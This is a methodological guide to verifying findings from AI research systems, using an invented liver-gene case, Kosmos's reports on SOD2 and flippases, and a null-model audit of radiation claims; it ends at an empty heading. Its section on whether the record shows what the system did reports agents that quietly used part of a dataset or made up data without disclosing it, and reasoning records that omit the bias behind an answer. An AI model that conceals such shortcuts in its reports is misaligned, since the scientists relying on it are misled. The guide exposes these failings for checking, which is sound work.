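# Checking an AI-generated scientific finding before acting on it

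## What counts as a finding and what counts as checking it

An AI research system is software that plans and carries out steps of scientific research, such as reading papers, analysing data and sometimes running experiments, and reports its results with little human direction. Present systems use large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts software as an AI research system only if it, rather than a human, chooses the next step within at least one stage of the research. This excludes a chatbot when a scientist asks it questions and steers every step. About twenty years ago, before large language models, a "Robot Scientist" formed hypotheses in yeast genetics, tested them by experiment and interpreted the results in a repeating cycle.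 Its machine-readable log of hypotheses let people audit each claim afterwards.

In a typical run, a scientist provides a dataset and a research objective in plain words. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. The system works in cycles for up to twelve hours. In each cycle it gives tasks to several agents, which are running copies of the software with one job each. Some agents write and run analysis code, others search the literature, and the system uses their results to choose the next tasks. At the end it produces three or four reports in which every statement cites either a publication or a notebook, a file that holds code and its output. Some systems also propose experiments. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) gives the example of Robin, a biomedical system. Human researchers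 test its treatment ideas in the laboratory.

The work behind each report is recorded in trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of steps, code and outputs from one agent working on one task. Provenance is the link from a statement in a report to the code or publication it rests on. Good provenance lets a reader quickly find the basis for a statement, but that basis may still be bad. Mitchener and colleagues themselves write that no automated method can reliably judge whether a traceable claim is accurate, novel and significant.

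### Three kinds of claim

A finding is a claim about the world that an AI system reports as a result, and a research team should treat it as a hypothesis until someone has checked it. Cory-Wright writes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that a hypothesis should be precise enough for people to test and perhaps disprove. "This gene matters in liver disease" doesn't meet that standard, because almost any result would fit it.

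Take an invented case. A hospital team studies scarring of the liver. It gives a system a table of gene activity, 20,000 genes measured in liver samples from 200 patients, half of them with scarring, and asks what protects the liver. The next morning it has a report about a gene, call it G, with three sentences at its centre:

- G is 30 per cent less active in the scarred samples than in the healthy ones.
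- Earlier work found that the protein made from G breaks down collagen, the main material of scars.
- G protects the liver against scarring.

Anyone with access to the sources can check the sentence about activity against the data table and the sentence about collagen against the literature. "G protects the liver" is an interpretation that joins the two, and it can't be settled from either source. Both sentences could be true even if G doesn't protect the liver, because scarring may kill the cells in which G is active, making low activity a result of the disease and not a cause.

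Mitchener and colleagues used the same division when they asked scientists to grade statements from Kosmos. For a data claim, the grader redid the analysis without seeing the system's code. For a literature claim, the grader searched for papers supporting or contradicting it. For an interpretation, the grader was told to assume the surrounding results were correct and judge, without running any analysis, whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from them. The standard for "supported" was therefore weaker for interpretations than for data claims, but the graders still judged a much smaller share of interpretations to be supported.

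Real reports usually mix the three. A single sentence may state a number, cite a paper and imply a cause, so the checker's first job is to separate these claims. Ding and colleagues argue that trust belongs to each claim separately and not to the system as a whole. They describe a recurring mistake in which readers trust an interpretation because it appears beside the report's soundest claim. In the liver case, confirming the 30 per cent figure does not show that the word "protects" is justified.

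### The checks, from cheap to expensive

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for whether others can see the data and analysis clearly enough to check them. The term also covers whether the data and analysis support the result. The report uses "replicability" for whether the result appears again when someone repeats the study with new data, and "generalizability" for whether it holds in other settings. Some fields swap "reproducibility" and "replicability", as the Association for Computing Machinery did in its 2016 definitions, so two people on one team can both report that they "reproduced" a result and mean different things. Here reproduction means getting the same result again from the same data, and replication means getting it from new data or a new experiment.

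**Reading the report and its record** takes hours or days. The reader traces each statement to its notebook or paper and looks for a mismatch. In the liver case, she might discover that the code dropped thirty samples and the report didn't mention it, or that the collagen paper concerned a different protein with a similar name. Luo and colleagues studied faults that a finished paper can hide in automated machine-learning research, including post-hoc selection, which means reporting whichever result came out best. The same fault can easily occur in biology. A report can present one analysis of G as if it were the only one, and the reader must open the logs to find the forty others. The raw output matters more than any summary. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to read a signal into errors and to be too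 optimistic about middling results. A reader will usually miss a fault in the data file itself, or a bug that looks like sensible code.

To catch that bug, the team needs to reproduce the finding, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, an analyst reruns the system's own code and checks that it produces the reported number. In the strong form, the analyst writes new code from the claim alone, which may also reveal that the system attached some patients' labels to the wrong samples. Asking the system to run again is a poor substitute for either. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs of Kosmos may not make the same discoveries. Even if a second run agrees with the first, it may contain the same mistake.

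When reproducing the result, the analyst also needs to judge how impressive the number is by comparing it with a null model, which is a calculation of the results that chance alone would produce. Even if no gene has anything to do with scarring, about 1,000 of 20,000 genes will look different between the two groups at the customary threshold, which one test in twenty passes by luck. A system that searches the list and then looks for a paper to match will therefore nearly always have something to report. A fairer standard is to shuffle the labels "scarred" and "healthy" among the samples at random, repeat the whole search, record the size of the strongest difference, and do this 1,000 times. If 300 of the shuffles yield a gene at least as striking as G, chance produces such a "discovery" about three times in ten. The shuffled search has to include every choice the system made, which is another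 reason to count the attempts in the logs.

Even a careful reanalysis inherits any flaws in the data. If the laboratory processed the scarred liver samples in March and the healthy ones in June, a difference caused by the processing will look like a difference between scarred and healthy livers, and every competent analyst who reanalyzes the data will find it again.

Cross-referencing means comparing the finding with publications, databases, patents, trial registries and unpublished work to learn whether others have supported it, contradicted it or already knew it. For G, the team may find that a company tested a drug against the same protein years ago and gave up, or that a rival group described the effect last spring. The team can also check whether the claim fits what neighbouring sciences have established, which *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* calls consilience. A claim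 that breaks the laws of thermodynamics is suspect however good its statistics. However, the literature is incomplete because journals favour positive results, so a failed attempt on G may not appear in it. Published results are often fragile too. EASE's *B – Triangulation* (2018), a digest from an association of science editors, gives estimates that only around 40 per cent of published findings replicate reliably. Agreement with the literature is also weak evidence when the system drew on that literature to form the claim.

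The next check is replication in other data, such as liver samples that another hospital collected and processed. A result that came from chance or a quirk of the first laboratory should disappear. If the second hospital treats a different population, the team also learns something about how general the finding is. At this stage, the team may be tempted to count a related result as a success. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* reserves "true replication" for work that examines the exact same finding in the same way, and warns that looser corroboration can become "pseudo" replication. If G shows no difference in the new samples but a related gene does, the claim about G has failed, and the related gene is a new hypothesis. Replication does not remove a bias that both datasets share. If people with scarred livers tend to be older and take more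 medicines everywhere, G may be low in every hospital's samples because of age or medicines.

A wet-lab experiment, one on physical material such as cells, tissue or chemicals, lets the team intervene after only observing so far. The team can switch off G in cultured liver cells and measure whether they lay down more collagen. This addresses cause directly, because the experimenter, not the disease, has changed the gene. But cells in a dish have no blood supply and usually no immune system, and the reagent that silences G may disturb other genes too. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes physical verification as slow, partial and itself in need of interpretation. In mathematics, by contrast, a candidate solution often takes almost no effort to verify, as Fang, Li and colleagues point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*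 (2026).

An orthogonal test examines the same claim by a method that would not share the first method's errors. The idea comes from triangulation in epidemiology. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as integrating results from approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. They add that agreement counts for most when any biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions.

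For G, inherited variation offers such a test. Some people are born with DNA variants that make G less active, and if G protects the liver, they should develop more scarring. Scarring cannot change the variants a person was born with, so low activity caused by those variants cannot be merely a result of the disease. A variant may also affect a neighbouring gene, which weakens the genetic test, but the cell experiment does not share that weakness. Two statistical methods applied to the same table of 200 patients would make a much poorer pair. *Causal inference with observational data* adds that researchers should choose the lines of evidence in advance, because anyone who picks them afterwards can pick the ones that agree. An orthogonal test need not take long. If another group has already published the genetic data, the team can run the genetic test in an afternoon, long before any cell experiment.

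Animal and human studies cost the most. In an animal, the team can see whether raising G reduces scarring in a whole liver and whether it does harm elsewhere, though a mouse with a chemically injured liver only roughly resembles a patient who has been ill for twenty years. Only a trial in people shows whether patients benefit and at what risk. Even a trial may not settle the original claim, because a drug aimed at G might help for some other reason, or fail because too little of it reached the liver.

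### Acting on a finding

Acting on a finding means committing something to it, and the size of that commitment varies enormously. The smallest is a single experiment, which takes a researcher two weeks and some leftover cells. A funded follow-up study takes a year or more of somebody's work. A publication or a patent application puts the claim before other people, who may build on it and will not all notice a correction. The largest is a drug-target programme, the effort to find a medicine that works through G and bring it to patients. Wyatt, Gilbert and colleagues (2011), in *Target Validation*, estimated that developing one approved drug takes 12 years or more and costs more than US$800 million, an old estimate that still conveys the scale.

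A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug is meant to act on. Open Targets' *Beyond associations* (2021), from a research partnership that helps scientists choose targets, treats the benefit to patients as part of the hypothesis, so "G is a drug target" means much more than "G is low in scarred livers". Target validation is gathering evidence that acting on the target would change the disease safely. *The Human Kinome Targeted by FDA Approved Multi-Target Drugs and Combination Products* divides the evidence of effect into three questions: is the target present in the diseased tissue, can a drug-like molecule alter its activity, and does altering it improve the disease in cells or animals? Safety needs separate evidence. For G, the second question may be the hardest, because a protective gene calls for a drug that raises activity, and chemists generally find it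 easier to block a protein than to stimulate one.

A team should demand more evidence before taking an action that costs more or is harder to undo. A one-in-ten chance that G protects the liver is ample reason to run the two-week experiment, which costs little if the answer is no and also serves as a check if the answer is yes. Starting a clinical trial on the same odds would be reckless, because volunteers would risk harm that nobody can reverse. The evidence needed also depends on which claim the team is relying on. To look for G in a second hospital's samples, the team needs only a data claim that has been reproduced. A drug programme depends on the interpretation, which has to hold in people. Between those two points, a team can divide the spending into stages and agree beforehand on a result that would end the work. Much of the expense comes in the late clinical trials, and Wyatt and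 colleagues argue that doomed projects need to stop before they get there.

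## Kosmos: reading an AI system's report claim by claim

Edison Scientific, a commercial spin-out of the research organisation FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025 at $200 a run. The company published seven findings at the same time, along with the records behind them and a test of how often statements in the reports are correct. An outsider can therefore trace a Kosmos claim back to the code that produced it and estimate how long that takes.

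### From a run to a report

Kosmos handles datasets of up to about 5 gigabytes and, in each cycle of a run, starts up to ten analysis and literature tasks in parallel. It adds summaries of their results to a shared store, which Mitchener and colleagues call a structured world model, and uses the store to choose the next tasks. Earlier systems lost coherence on long projects because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. With the store, an average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, which execute 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers. The design also makes the results harder to check, because later tasks depend on summaries of earlier ones and a mistake in an early summary can misdirect much of the run.

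The report covers only a small part of the run. On average it contains three or four narratives, each describing one discovery in about 25 claims that rest on eight or nine trajectories. (Mitchener and colleagues sometimes call each narrative a report.) A whole report therefore contains 75 to 100 claims and draws on at most about 36 of the roughly 200 trajectories. The rest contain the abandoned ideas and failed attempts, so a reader who wants to know how many analyses Kosmos tried before it found a striking one has to look there.

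People also shape the result before a reader sees it. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, the team had Kosmos write up its discoveries after 8 cycles and again after 35. They preferred the earlier version, wrote new titles and summaries for it by hand, and generated the final report from those. In a study of solar cells, the instructions included a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated one of the performance measures, so somebody had already caught an error and tried again. Sam Rodriques and Michaela Hinks (2025) warn in Edison's launch announcement that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that this risk grows with longer runs. They add that Edison often runs it several times on one objective to sample different lines of research. None of this is improper, but a finding picked from five runs is weaker evidence than the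 same finding from a single run.

Edison has since replaced this version, which White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call "Legacy Kosmos" in *How We Built Kosmos*. They describe its successor as a persistent agent that writes code, discusses the approach with the scientist and takes feedback as it works. They give no accuracy figure for the successor, so the numbers below apply to the 2025 system.

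### The accuracy test

Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports that the team considered representative. The experts read each report for context but did not see Kosmos's code and were told not to follow the citations. They judged 79.4 per cent of the statements to be supported. The counts and ranges in this table were calculated from the published percentages. Each range is a 95 per cent Wilson interval, which shows the true rates that would fit the result from a sample of that size.

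| Kind of statement | Supported | Implied count | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

Kosmos got 11 of 19 interpretations right, but with so small a sample, its true accuracy on interpretations might be anywhere from just over a third to about three quarters. All the statements came from only three reports, which makes the uncertainty greater still.

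The published examples of failed statements come from a study of mice whose brains survived injury better when the animals cooled down. In one data claim, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between a group of membrane fats and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The grader redid the analysis, found a weak and non-significant correlation, and concluded that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. In a literature claim, Kosmos said that carnosine has a specialised role at the cell membrane. The grader objected that carnosine dissolves in water and probably acts mostly elsewhere.

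The failed interpretation concerned polyunsaturated fats, which made up 31.0 per cent of one class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in the mice kept warm. Kosmos presented the difference as an adaptation that could help preserve the membranes. The untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6 per cent, and the grader doubted that such a small shift would have any effect, so the conclusion would not follow even if all the numbers were correct.

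The grading was lenient in some respects. A data claim could pass even if its exact numbers didn't match, as long as the grader's analysis supported the central idea. When an unclear statement left a grader unsure, Edison's team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, so some statements may have been easier for graders to judge than they are for an ordinary reader. The graders had also read the report, so before they began they knew which answer Kosmos had reached.

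The test also measured whether statements were true, not whether the cited notebooks supported them. The graders never opened the notebooks, so a statement could pass even if the code behind it was faulty, as long as another analysis supported it.

A true statement can also mislead, as in Kosmos's work on type 2 diabetes. The system ranked thousands of DNA variants by a score it devised, which included a point for evidence from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that locates where proteins attach to DNA. Mitchener and colleagues report that the top-scoring fifth of the variants had ChIP-seq support 3.3 times as often as the bottom fifth, and treat this as confirmation that the ranking works. But ChIP-seq support itself raised a variant's score, so the comparison confirms very little.

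Later in the same study, Kosmos tested whether five genes near the best variant were targets of any of 12 regulatory proteins. It found one significant match, to a protein called ATF3, at p = 0.042, and used ATF3 to help explain how the variant protects against diabetes. In 12 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold, luck alone produces at least one match about 46 per cent of the time, and Kosmos searched several databases. An expert who repeated the calculation would get 0.042 and mark the statement as supported. A reader can see the problem only by finding out how many tests Kosmos ran.

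### Errors and hours in one narrative

The test implies 21 failed statements: eight about data, five about literature and eight interpretations. At that rate, a narrative of 25 claims will contain about five wrong ones on average. If its claims are mixed as in the test, roughly two of the five will be about data, one will be about literature and two will be interpretations. Interpretations have the highest failure rate, but a reader who checks only those will miss more than half of the errors.

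If every claim failed independently, the chance that all 25 were right would be 0.794 to the 25th power, or about 0.3 per cent. The real chance is higher because errors cluster. About three claims rest on each trajectory, and an agent that has mixed up the mice will get every correlation in that notebook wrong. In the extreme case, where the claims from one trajectory are either all right or all wrong, a narrative has eight or nine chances to fail instead of 25, and would be entirely right about 13 to 16 per cent of the time. Clustering leaves the average at five errors per narrative but spreads them unevenly, so some narratives will have almost none and others will have many. It also helps the checker, since one wrong claim is a reason to suspect everything else from the same notebook.

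Redoing the analyses behind one Kosmos narrative would take a scientist about 16 to 18 hours. For a report of three or four narratives, it would take 48 to 72 hours, or six to nine working days. These figures assume two hours per analysis notebook, as Mitchener and colleagues did when they estimated the labour Kosmos saves. Kosmos itself runs for up to 12 hours.

This estimate is rough. It treats every trajectory as a data analysis, and the two hours is an assumed time for doing an analysis the first time. Checking one may take less time if someone only reads the code, or a day if they find a discrepancy. The estimate also leaves out reading the cited papers, at perhaps 15 minutes each, and discussing whether the interpretation holds. Two weeks of checking is still short compared with the six months or so that seven scientists who used Kosmos estimated they would have needed to reach the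 findings of a 20-cycle run. That comparison covers only work at a computer, not the time an experiment takes.

### SOD2 and scarring of the heart

One of the seven findings concerns superoxide dismutase 2 (SOD2), an enzyme that protects cells from harmful oxygen compounds. Kosmos reported that people whose genes give them more SOD2 in the blood tend to have less scarring of the heart muscle, and that the enzyme may be the reason. It used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited variants as a natural experiment. The team in the liver example could test gene G the same way. Kosmos worked from public tables that link DNA variants to protein levels in blood and to native T1, a reading from a heart scan. T1 rises with scar tissue but also when the muscle swells with fluid, so describing a lower T1 as less scarring is an interpretation.

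The objective given to Kosmos listed colocalisation among the methods to use. Colocalisation estimates whether a single variant affects both the protein and the heart, or whether two nearby variants each affect one of them. Without this check, the analysis might attribute a neighbouring gene's effect to SOD2.

The colocalisation run failed. Many p-values in the table were so small that the file stored them as zero, and Kosmos mistook thousands of variants for the leading one. Columns with the same name collided when the code merged two tables, and information the method needed on variability and variant frequency was missing. Kosmos left the run unrepaired and switched to fine-mapping, which narrows a stretch of DNA down to the variants most likely to be responsible. It found a set near SOD2 whose effects were in a consistent direction.

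Mitchener and colleagues then give a probability of 0.9999 that SOD2 levels and T1 share a causal variant. Colocalisation usually produces this kind of figure, but that analysis had just failed, so a reader should find the notebook that produced the figure and check whether it contained the missing information. A human analysis reached almost the same probability, which makes a serious error at this step unlikely. Without that analysis, a reader should investigate the switch of methods first.

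The two analyses agree closely throughout. Kosmos estimated the effect of SOD2 on T1 at −0.231, and the human analysts estimated it at −0.258. A negative number means that more SOD2 goes with a lower T1 reading. Each analysis found 32 proteins that passed a strict significance threshold, and 31 of them were the same. Across those 31, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.9991.

This successful reproduction largely rules out a coding error in the main result, but it can't rule out problems that the two analyses share. Mitchener and colleagues write that Mendelian randomisation eliminates confounding, but that is true only if the variants affect the heart solely through SOD2. According to the data description given to Kosmos, the protein and heart measurements also came from the same cohort. When both measurements come from the same people and the variants predict the protein only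 weakly, the estimate is biased towards the ordinary correlation that the method is meant to avoid, and a human who analyses the same tables will get the same bias.

Kosmos also proposed a mechanism, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It reported that one variant, in the part of the SOD2 message that regulates how much protein the cell makes, disrupts a binding site for miR-222. This is a microRNA, a short piece of RNA that can reduce the production of a protein. Mitchener and colleagues checked current databases of predicted binding sites and found no miR-222 site at that position. Earlier research does show that miR-222 binds somewhere in this region and regulates SOD2, which makes a general link plausible but doesn't support the claim about this variant. A reader who checked only the general link would have missed that the specific claim is unsupported.

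Edison counts SOD2 among four novel contributions to science, but in the Kosmos paper Mitchener and colleagues list it under new support for existing discoveries, and the details they give make the novelty fairly narrow. Mouse studies had already connected the enzyme with this kind of heart damage. In 2023, Nauffal and colleagues, whose T1 data Kosmos used, had reported that SOD2 levels correlate with heart scarring in people. Reddy and colleagues were preparing a manuscript that applied the same kind of genetic analysis to the same question, and SOD2 was the most significant protein in their analysis too. The new parts are the genetic evidence of cause in humans and the suggestion that SOD2 in the blood is protective, whereas most earlier work concerned its role inside cells.

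In November 2025 they wrote that laboratory experiments to test the proposed mechanisms were under way. White and colleagues' account of Kosmos six months later includes no result from those experiments. A team interested in SOD2 should treat the outcome as unknown and ask the group directly, because outsiders can't tell whether the experiments failed or are unfinished.

### Flippases in ageing neurons

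Edison presents a finding about the entorhinal cortex as its most original. This brain region is involved in memory and is damaged early in Alzheimer's disease. Kosmos was asked to explain why neurons there are more vulnerable in old age than similar neurons elsewhere in the cortex. It had data on gene activity in brain cells from 23 mice aged 6 to 28 months. It first found that a gene called *Atp10a* was unusually active in the vulnerable neurons of old mice, and then that the gene's activity fell as the animals aged.

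*Atp10a* carries the instructions for a flippase, a protein that moves certain fat molecules from the outer face of the cell membrane to the inner face. Kosmos checked whether other flippases made up for the decline and found that nine more declined too. Flippases normally keep a fat called phosphatidylserine on the inner face. When it appears on the outer face, it signals microglia, the brain's immune cells, to engulf the cell. Kosmos therefore proposed that ageing neurons in this region lose their flippases, expose phosphatidylserine and are engulfed. In support, it found that genes for engulfing cells became more active in the microglia.

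Unlike the SOD2 finding, which had a human reanalysis of the same data, the flippase finding was checked in data from other research groups. Mitchener and colleagues looked for the pattern in a published dataset on ageing mice and found it again, with a smaller effect. They also compared brain tissue from people who had died with and without early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Flippase activity was lower in the entorhinal cortex of people with early signs, but showed no such decline in a region that the disease reaches later. This is evidence of replication, since a quirk of the original mice could not have produced the results in either dataset.

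But Edison's own data-analysis agent did much of this checking. Mitchener and colleagues gave it the Kosmos claim in full, including the phrase "systemic flippase collapse", and asked it to test the claim in five separate runs per dataset. All five runs supported the claim in both the original mice and the other mice, and four of five supported it in the human data.

The agent makes somewhat different choices on each run, so a result that holds up in five runs probably doesn't depend on a single coding mistake or arbitrary setting. But the five runs amount to one analyst examining one new dataset five times, so a misunderstanding built into the agent can turn up in all of them. The runs also started from the expected answer, so the agent may have settled on an analysis that produces it. The human run that disagreed is the one to open first, because its code may show which choice the result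 depends on.

A stronger check would use an analyst who has not seen the claim, or who writes down the genes, the comparison and the expected direction before analyzing the new data. Many genes become less active with age, so to judge how unusual the decline is, the analyst could also draw thousands of random sets of ten genes and count how many decline as much as the ten flippases. An outside audit, *When AI Does Science* (2025), applied this kind of comparison with chance to three other Kosmos hypotheses.

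Every dataset in this chain measures gene activity. Nobody in the study measured phosphatidylserine on the surface of a neuron or watched microglia engulf one, so the central part of the explanation remains an inference. Edison said at launch that it was also testing this finding in the laboratory.

### Whether the record shows what the system did

Somebody found the failed colocalisation run by reading the record. Luo and colleagues, cited in the previous section for their warning about faults that a finished paper can hide, also measured how much logs help. They used two systems that automate machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

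In one experiment, researchers gave AI systems a puzzle dataset in which they had secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test answers. A valid method should score no higher than about 80 or 70 per cent respectively, so a higher score is a sign that something has gone wrong. One run of Agent Laboratory reported 71 per cent where the ceiling was 70, and the code showed that the system had used only part of the dataset. In another run, the system made up its own dataset to speed up prototyping, according to the log. That run scored 66 per cent, below the ceiling, so its score would not have made a reader suspicious. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed what the system had done.

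Luo and colleagues then tried to detect such faults automatically. When their reviewer had only the finished paper, it classified 51 per cent of cases correctly, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it reached 74 per cent. The reviewer was a language model, so the experiment didn't measure how much human readers would gain. People may tire of long logs, but an expert in the field may notice things that a model overlooks.

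Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents reach an answer. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas of science, such as working out the structure of a molecule or identifying the metal ions in a solution. For a sample of the runs, they labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and mapped how the steps connected. In 68 per cent of the sampled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis it never tried to test. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 per cent, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7 per cent.

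These figures need some caution. A language model did the labelling, although it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 25 records. Not every unused result matters, and agents ignored evidence most often in routine tasks, where they also performed best. The study did not include Kosmos, and its three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. The flippase record is a partial exception, because there Kosmos proposed that other flippases compensate, tested the idea and dropped it. When an agent ignores a result, the result is usually still in the trajectory, so a reader can search there for evidence missing from the narrative.

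The written reasoning in a trajectory is less trustworthy than the code. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments showing that language models can follow a social bias in reaching an answer and omit it from their written reasoning. It also warns that these reasoning records are usually too long for people to review. An agent might write that it excluded ten samples for poor quality when the code excluded them because of a formatting error. The code and its output show which samples went into the analysis, but not why the model chose that analysis over another. The written explanation may not show that either.

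To make the record easier to audit, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) proposes that agents keep an explicit account of their hypotheses, including the ones they overturned, and of the questions they left open. With such an account, a reader of the SOD2 report would have seen straight away that colocalisation had failed. But a language model still writes the account, so the reader would need to check that against the code too.

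### An order of reading

A team that can't spend nine days on a report can choose one narrative and read it in an order that exposes fatal problems early. It helps to have two people, one of whom doesn't look at the code until step 5.

1. **Read the instructions.** Find the exact objective, the description of the data and the number of runs. If the objective prescribed the method, as it did for SOD2, the system deserves no credit for choosing it. Ask whether anyone selected or rewrote the narrative.
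2. **Mark the claims that the conclusion needs.** Most narratives contain background that could be wrong without consequence. Split any sentence that mixes a number, a citation and a cause.
3. **Test the interpretation on paper.** Assume that every number is right and ask whether the conclusion follows. This takes an hour and no code, and it would have stopped the claim about membrane fats.
4. **Open the notebooks behind the essential data claims.** The first person reads the code and its output before the agent's commentary. She counts the samples that enter and leave each step, and looks for error messages, changes of method and the number of tests.
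5. **Redo those analyses without looking.** Meanwhile the second person writes new code from the claim and the raw data. If three notebooks carry the argument, this takes about six hours on Edison's assumption. The two then compare results, and a disagreement puts every claim from that notebook in doubt.
6. **Search the trajectories that the narrative leaves out.** Look for the same gene, protein or question. A contradictory result there may matter more than anything in the report, and the number of attempts determines how impressive the successful one is.
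7. **Check the specific part of each literature claim.** Read the cited passage, then consult a source that the system did not use. For miR-222, the useful question was whether it binds at that exact position, and a database search answered it.

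## Kosmos in radiation biology: re-analysing the claims against chance

About four in five Kosmos statements passed Mitchener and colleagues' accuracy test, but the graders did not have to compare any result with a null model. In November 2025, Humza Nusrat of Henry Ford Health in Detroit and Omar Nusrat of Toronto Metropolitan University made that comparison for three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation. Their audit, *When AI Does Science*, rebuilds each analysis from public data and compares the genes Kosmos picked with genes drawn at random.

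### Building a null model from random genes

One claim tested this way was Kosmos's proposal that breast-cancer cells switch on a certain group of genes more strongly after irradiation if a gene called CDO1 was more active beforehand. The data covered 16 cell lines, which are populations of cells grown in the laboratory.

1. Turn the claim into one number. For each line, Nusrat and Nusrat took the activity of CDO1 before irradiation and the average change in the gene group afterwards. The correlation between the two was 0.70, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.
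2. Draw a gene at random from the same data and calculate its correlation with the same change.
3. Repeat this for 10,000 random genes. The spread of their correlations is the null distribution.
4. Count the random genes with a correlation at least as strong as 0.70 in either direction. About 39 qualified, so the empirical p-value is 39 divided by 10,000, or 0.0039.

The p-value is "empirical" because it comes from a count rather than a formula. It is the share of random genes that match CDO1, not the probability that the claim is false.

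Shuffling the labels, as in the liver example, breaks every link between the genes and the outcome, so it tests whether a gene is related to the outcome at all. Drawing random genes leaves those links in place and tests whether this gene is more closely related to the outcome than most. The two tests can give very different results. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) studied signatures, which are sets of genes whose combined activity serves as a marker. A signature of laughing after a meal predicted survival among 295 breast-cancer patients, and so did one taken from the brains of bullied mice. Of 47 published breast-cancer signatures, 28 did no better than random signatures of the same size. Random signatures did so well mainly because tumours whose cells divide quickly are more dangerous,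 and the activity of more than half the genes measured was correlated with tumour growth.

Nusrat and Nusrat obtained these results:

| Claim | Data | Result | Random draws at least as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-repair genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | ρ = −0.40 | 75.6% of 10,000 gene sets |
| OGT predicts the repressed genes | 16 cell lines | r = 0.23 | 34.1% of 10,000 genes |
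| CDO1 predicts the induced genes | 16 cell lines | r = 0.70 | 0.39% of 10,000 genes |
| 12-gene score ranks patients by risk | 248 patients | concordance 0.613 | 1.66% of 5,000 signatures |
| 12-gene score, size of the effect | 248 patients | hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.38% of 5,000 signatures |

### DNA repair and p53 in four cell lines

The protein p53 responds to DNA damage by switching on other genes. Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair machinery before irradiation show a stronger p53 response afterwards. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the five repair genes Kosmos named and compared the result with the average rise in nine p53 target genes six hours after irradiation. Only four cell lines had complete data.

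They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the lines on one measure with their order on the other. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For four lines, ρ equals 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. If the lines are arranged by repair activity, their p53 responses can fall in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, few enough to list:

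| Size of ρ, ignoring the sign | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

A correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction appears in 18 of the 24 possible orders of the four lines, or 75 per cent. The 10,000 random gene sets gave almost the same figure, 75.6 per cent, because they all rank those same four lines. Nusrat and Nusrat also give a p-value of about 0.60 from the standard Spearman test. That value matches a formula meant for larger samples, and the exact p-value is 0.75.

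The list also shows that no result from these four lines could have confirmed the claim at the usual threshold. Only two of the 24 orders give a perfect correlation, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. If Kosmos had predicted a positive relationship in advance, a perfect match would have given a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, but swapping any two neighbouring lines would have raised it to 0.17. A fifth line would help only a little, since the two-sided p-value would be 0.017 for a perfect match but 0.083 after one such swap.

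Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted in their results but "not supported" in their abstract, which is fairer. The correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, which gives no reason to believe the claim. But it doesn't refute the claim either, because even with a moderate positive relationship across many cell lines, some samples of four would show a negative correlation. Kosmos was wrong to present the pattern as a discovery at all, and a reader could have caught the error by checking how many cell lines were used.

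### Two genes in sixteen breast-cancer lines

For the second hypothesis, Nusrat and Nusrat measured how gene activity changed 24 hours after a dose of radiation. They took the 250 genes whose response varied most between lines and sorted them into three groups of genes that rose and fell together. They called the group with the largest average fall the repressed module and the one with the largest average rise the induced module. Kosmos had proposed that the gene OGT predicts the strength of the repressed module and CDO1 that of the induced module.

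OGT's correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation between lines, and a third of random genes correlate as strongly. The positive sign also fits poorly with Kosmos's claim. The module's score is an average change in activity, so stronger repression makes it more negative, and a positive correlation means that lines with more OGT repressed these genes slightly less. However, the auditors derived the modules themselves, and if their repressed group differs from the one Kosmos used, the claim about OGT may have failed partly for that reason.

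CDO1 did much better. Its correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half the variation, and Nusrat and Nusrat consider it the only well-supported discovery among the three hypotheses. That count does not include OGT. If each gene is counted as a separate claim, one of four was well supported.

### A twelve-gene score for prostate cancer

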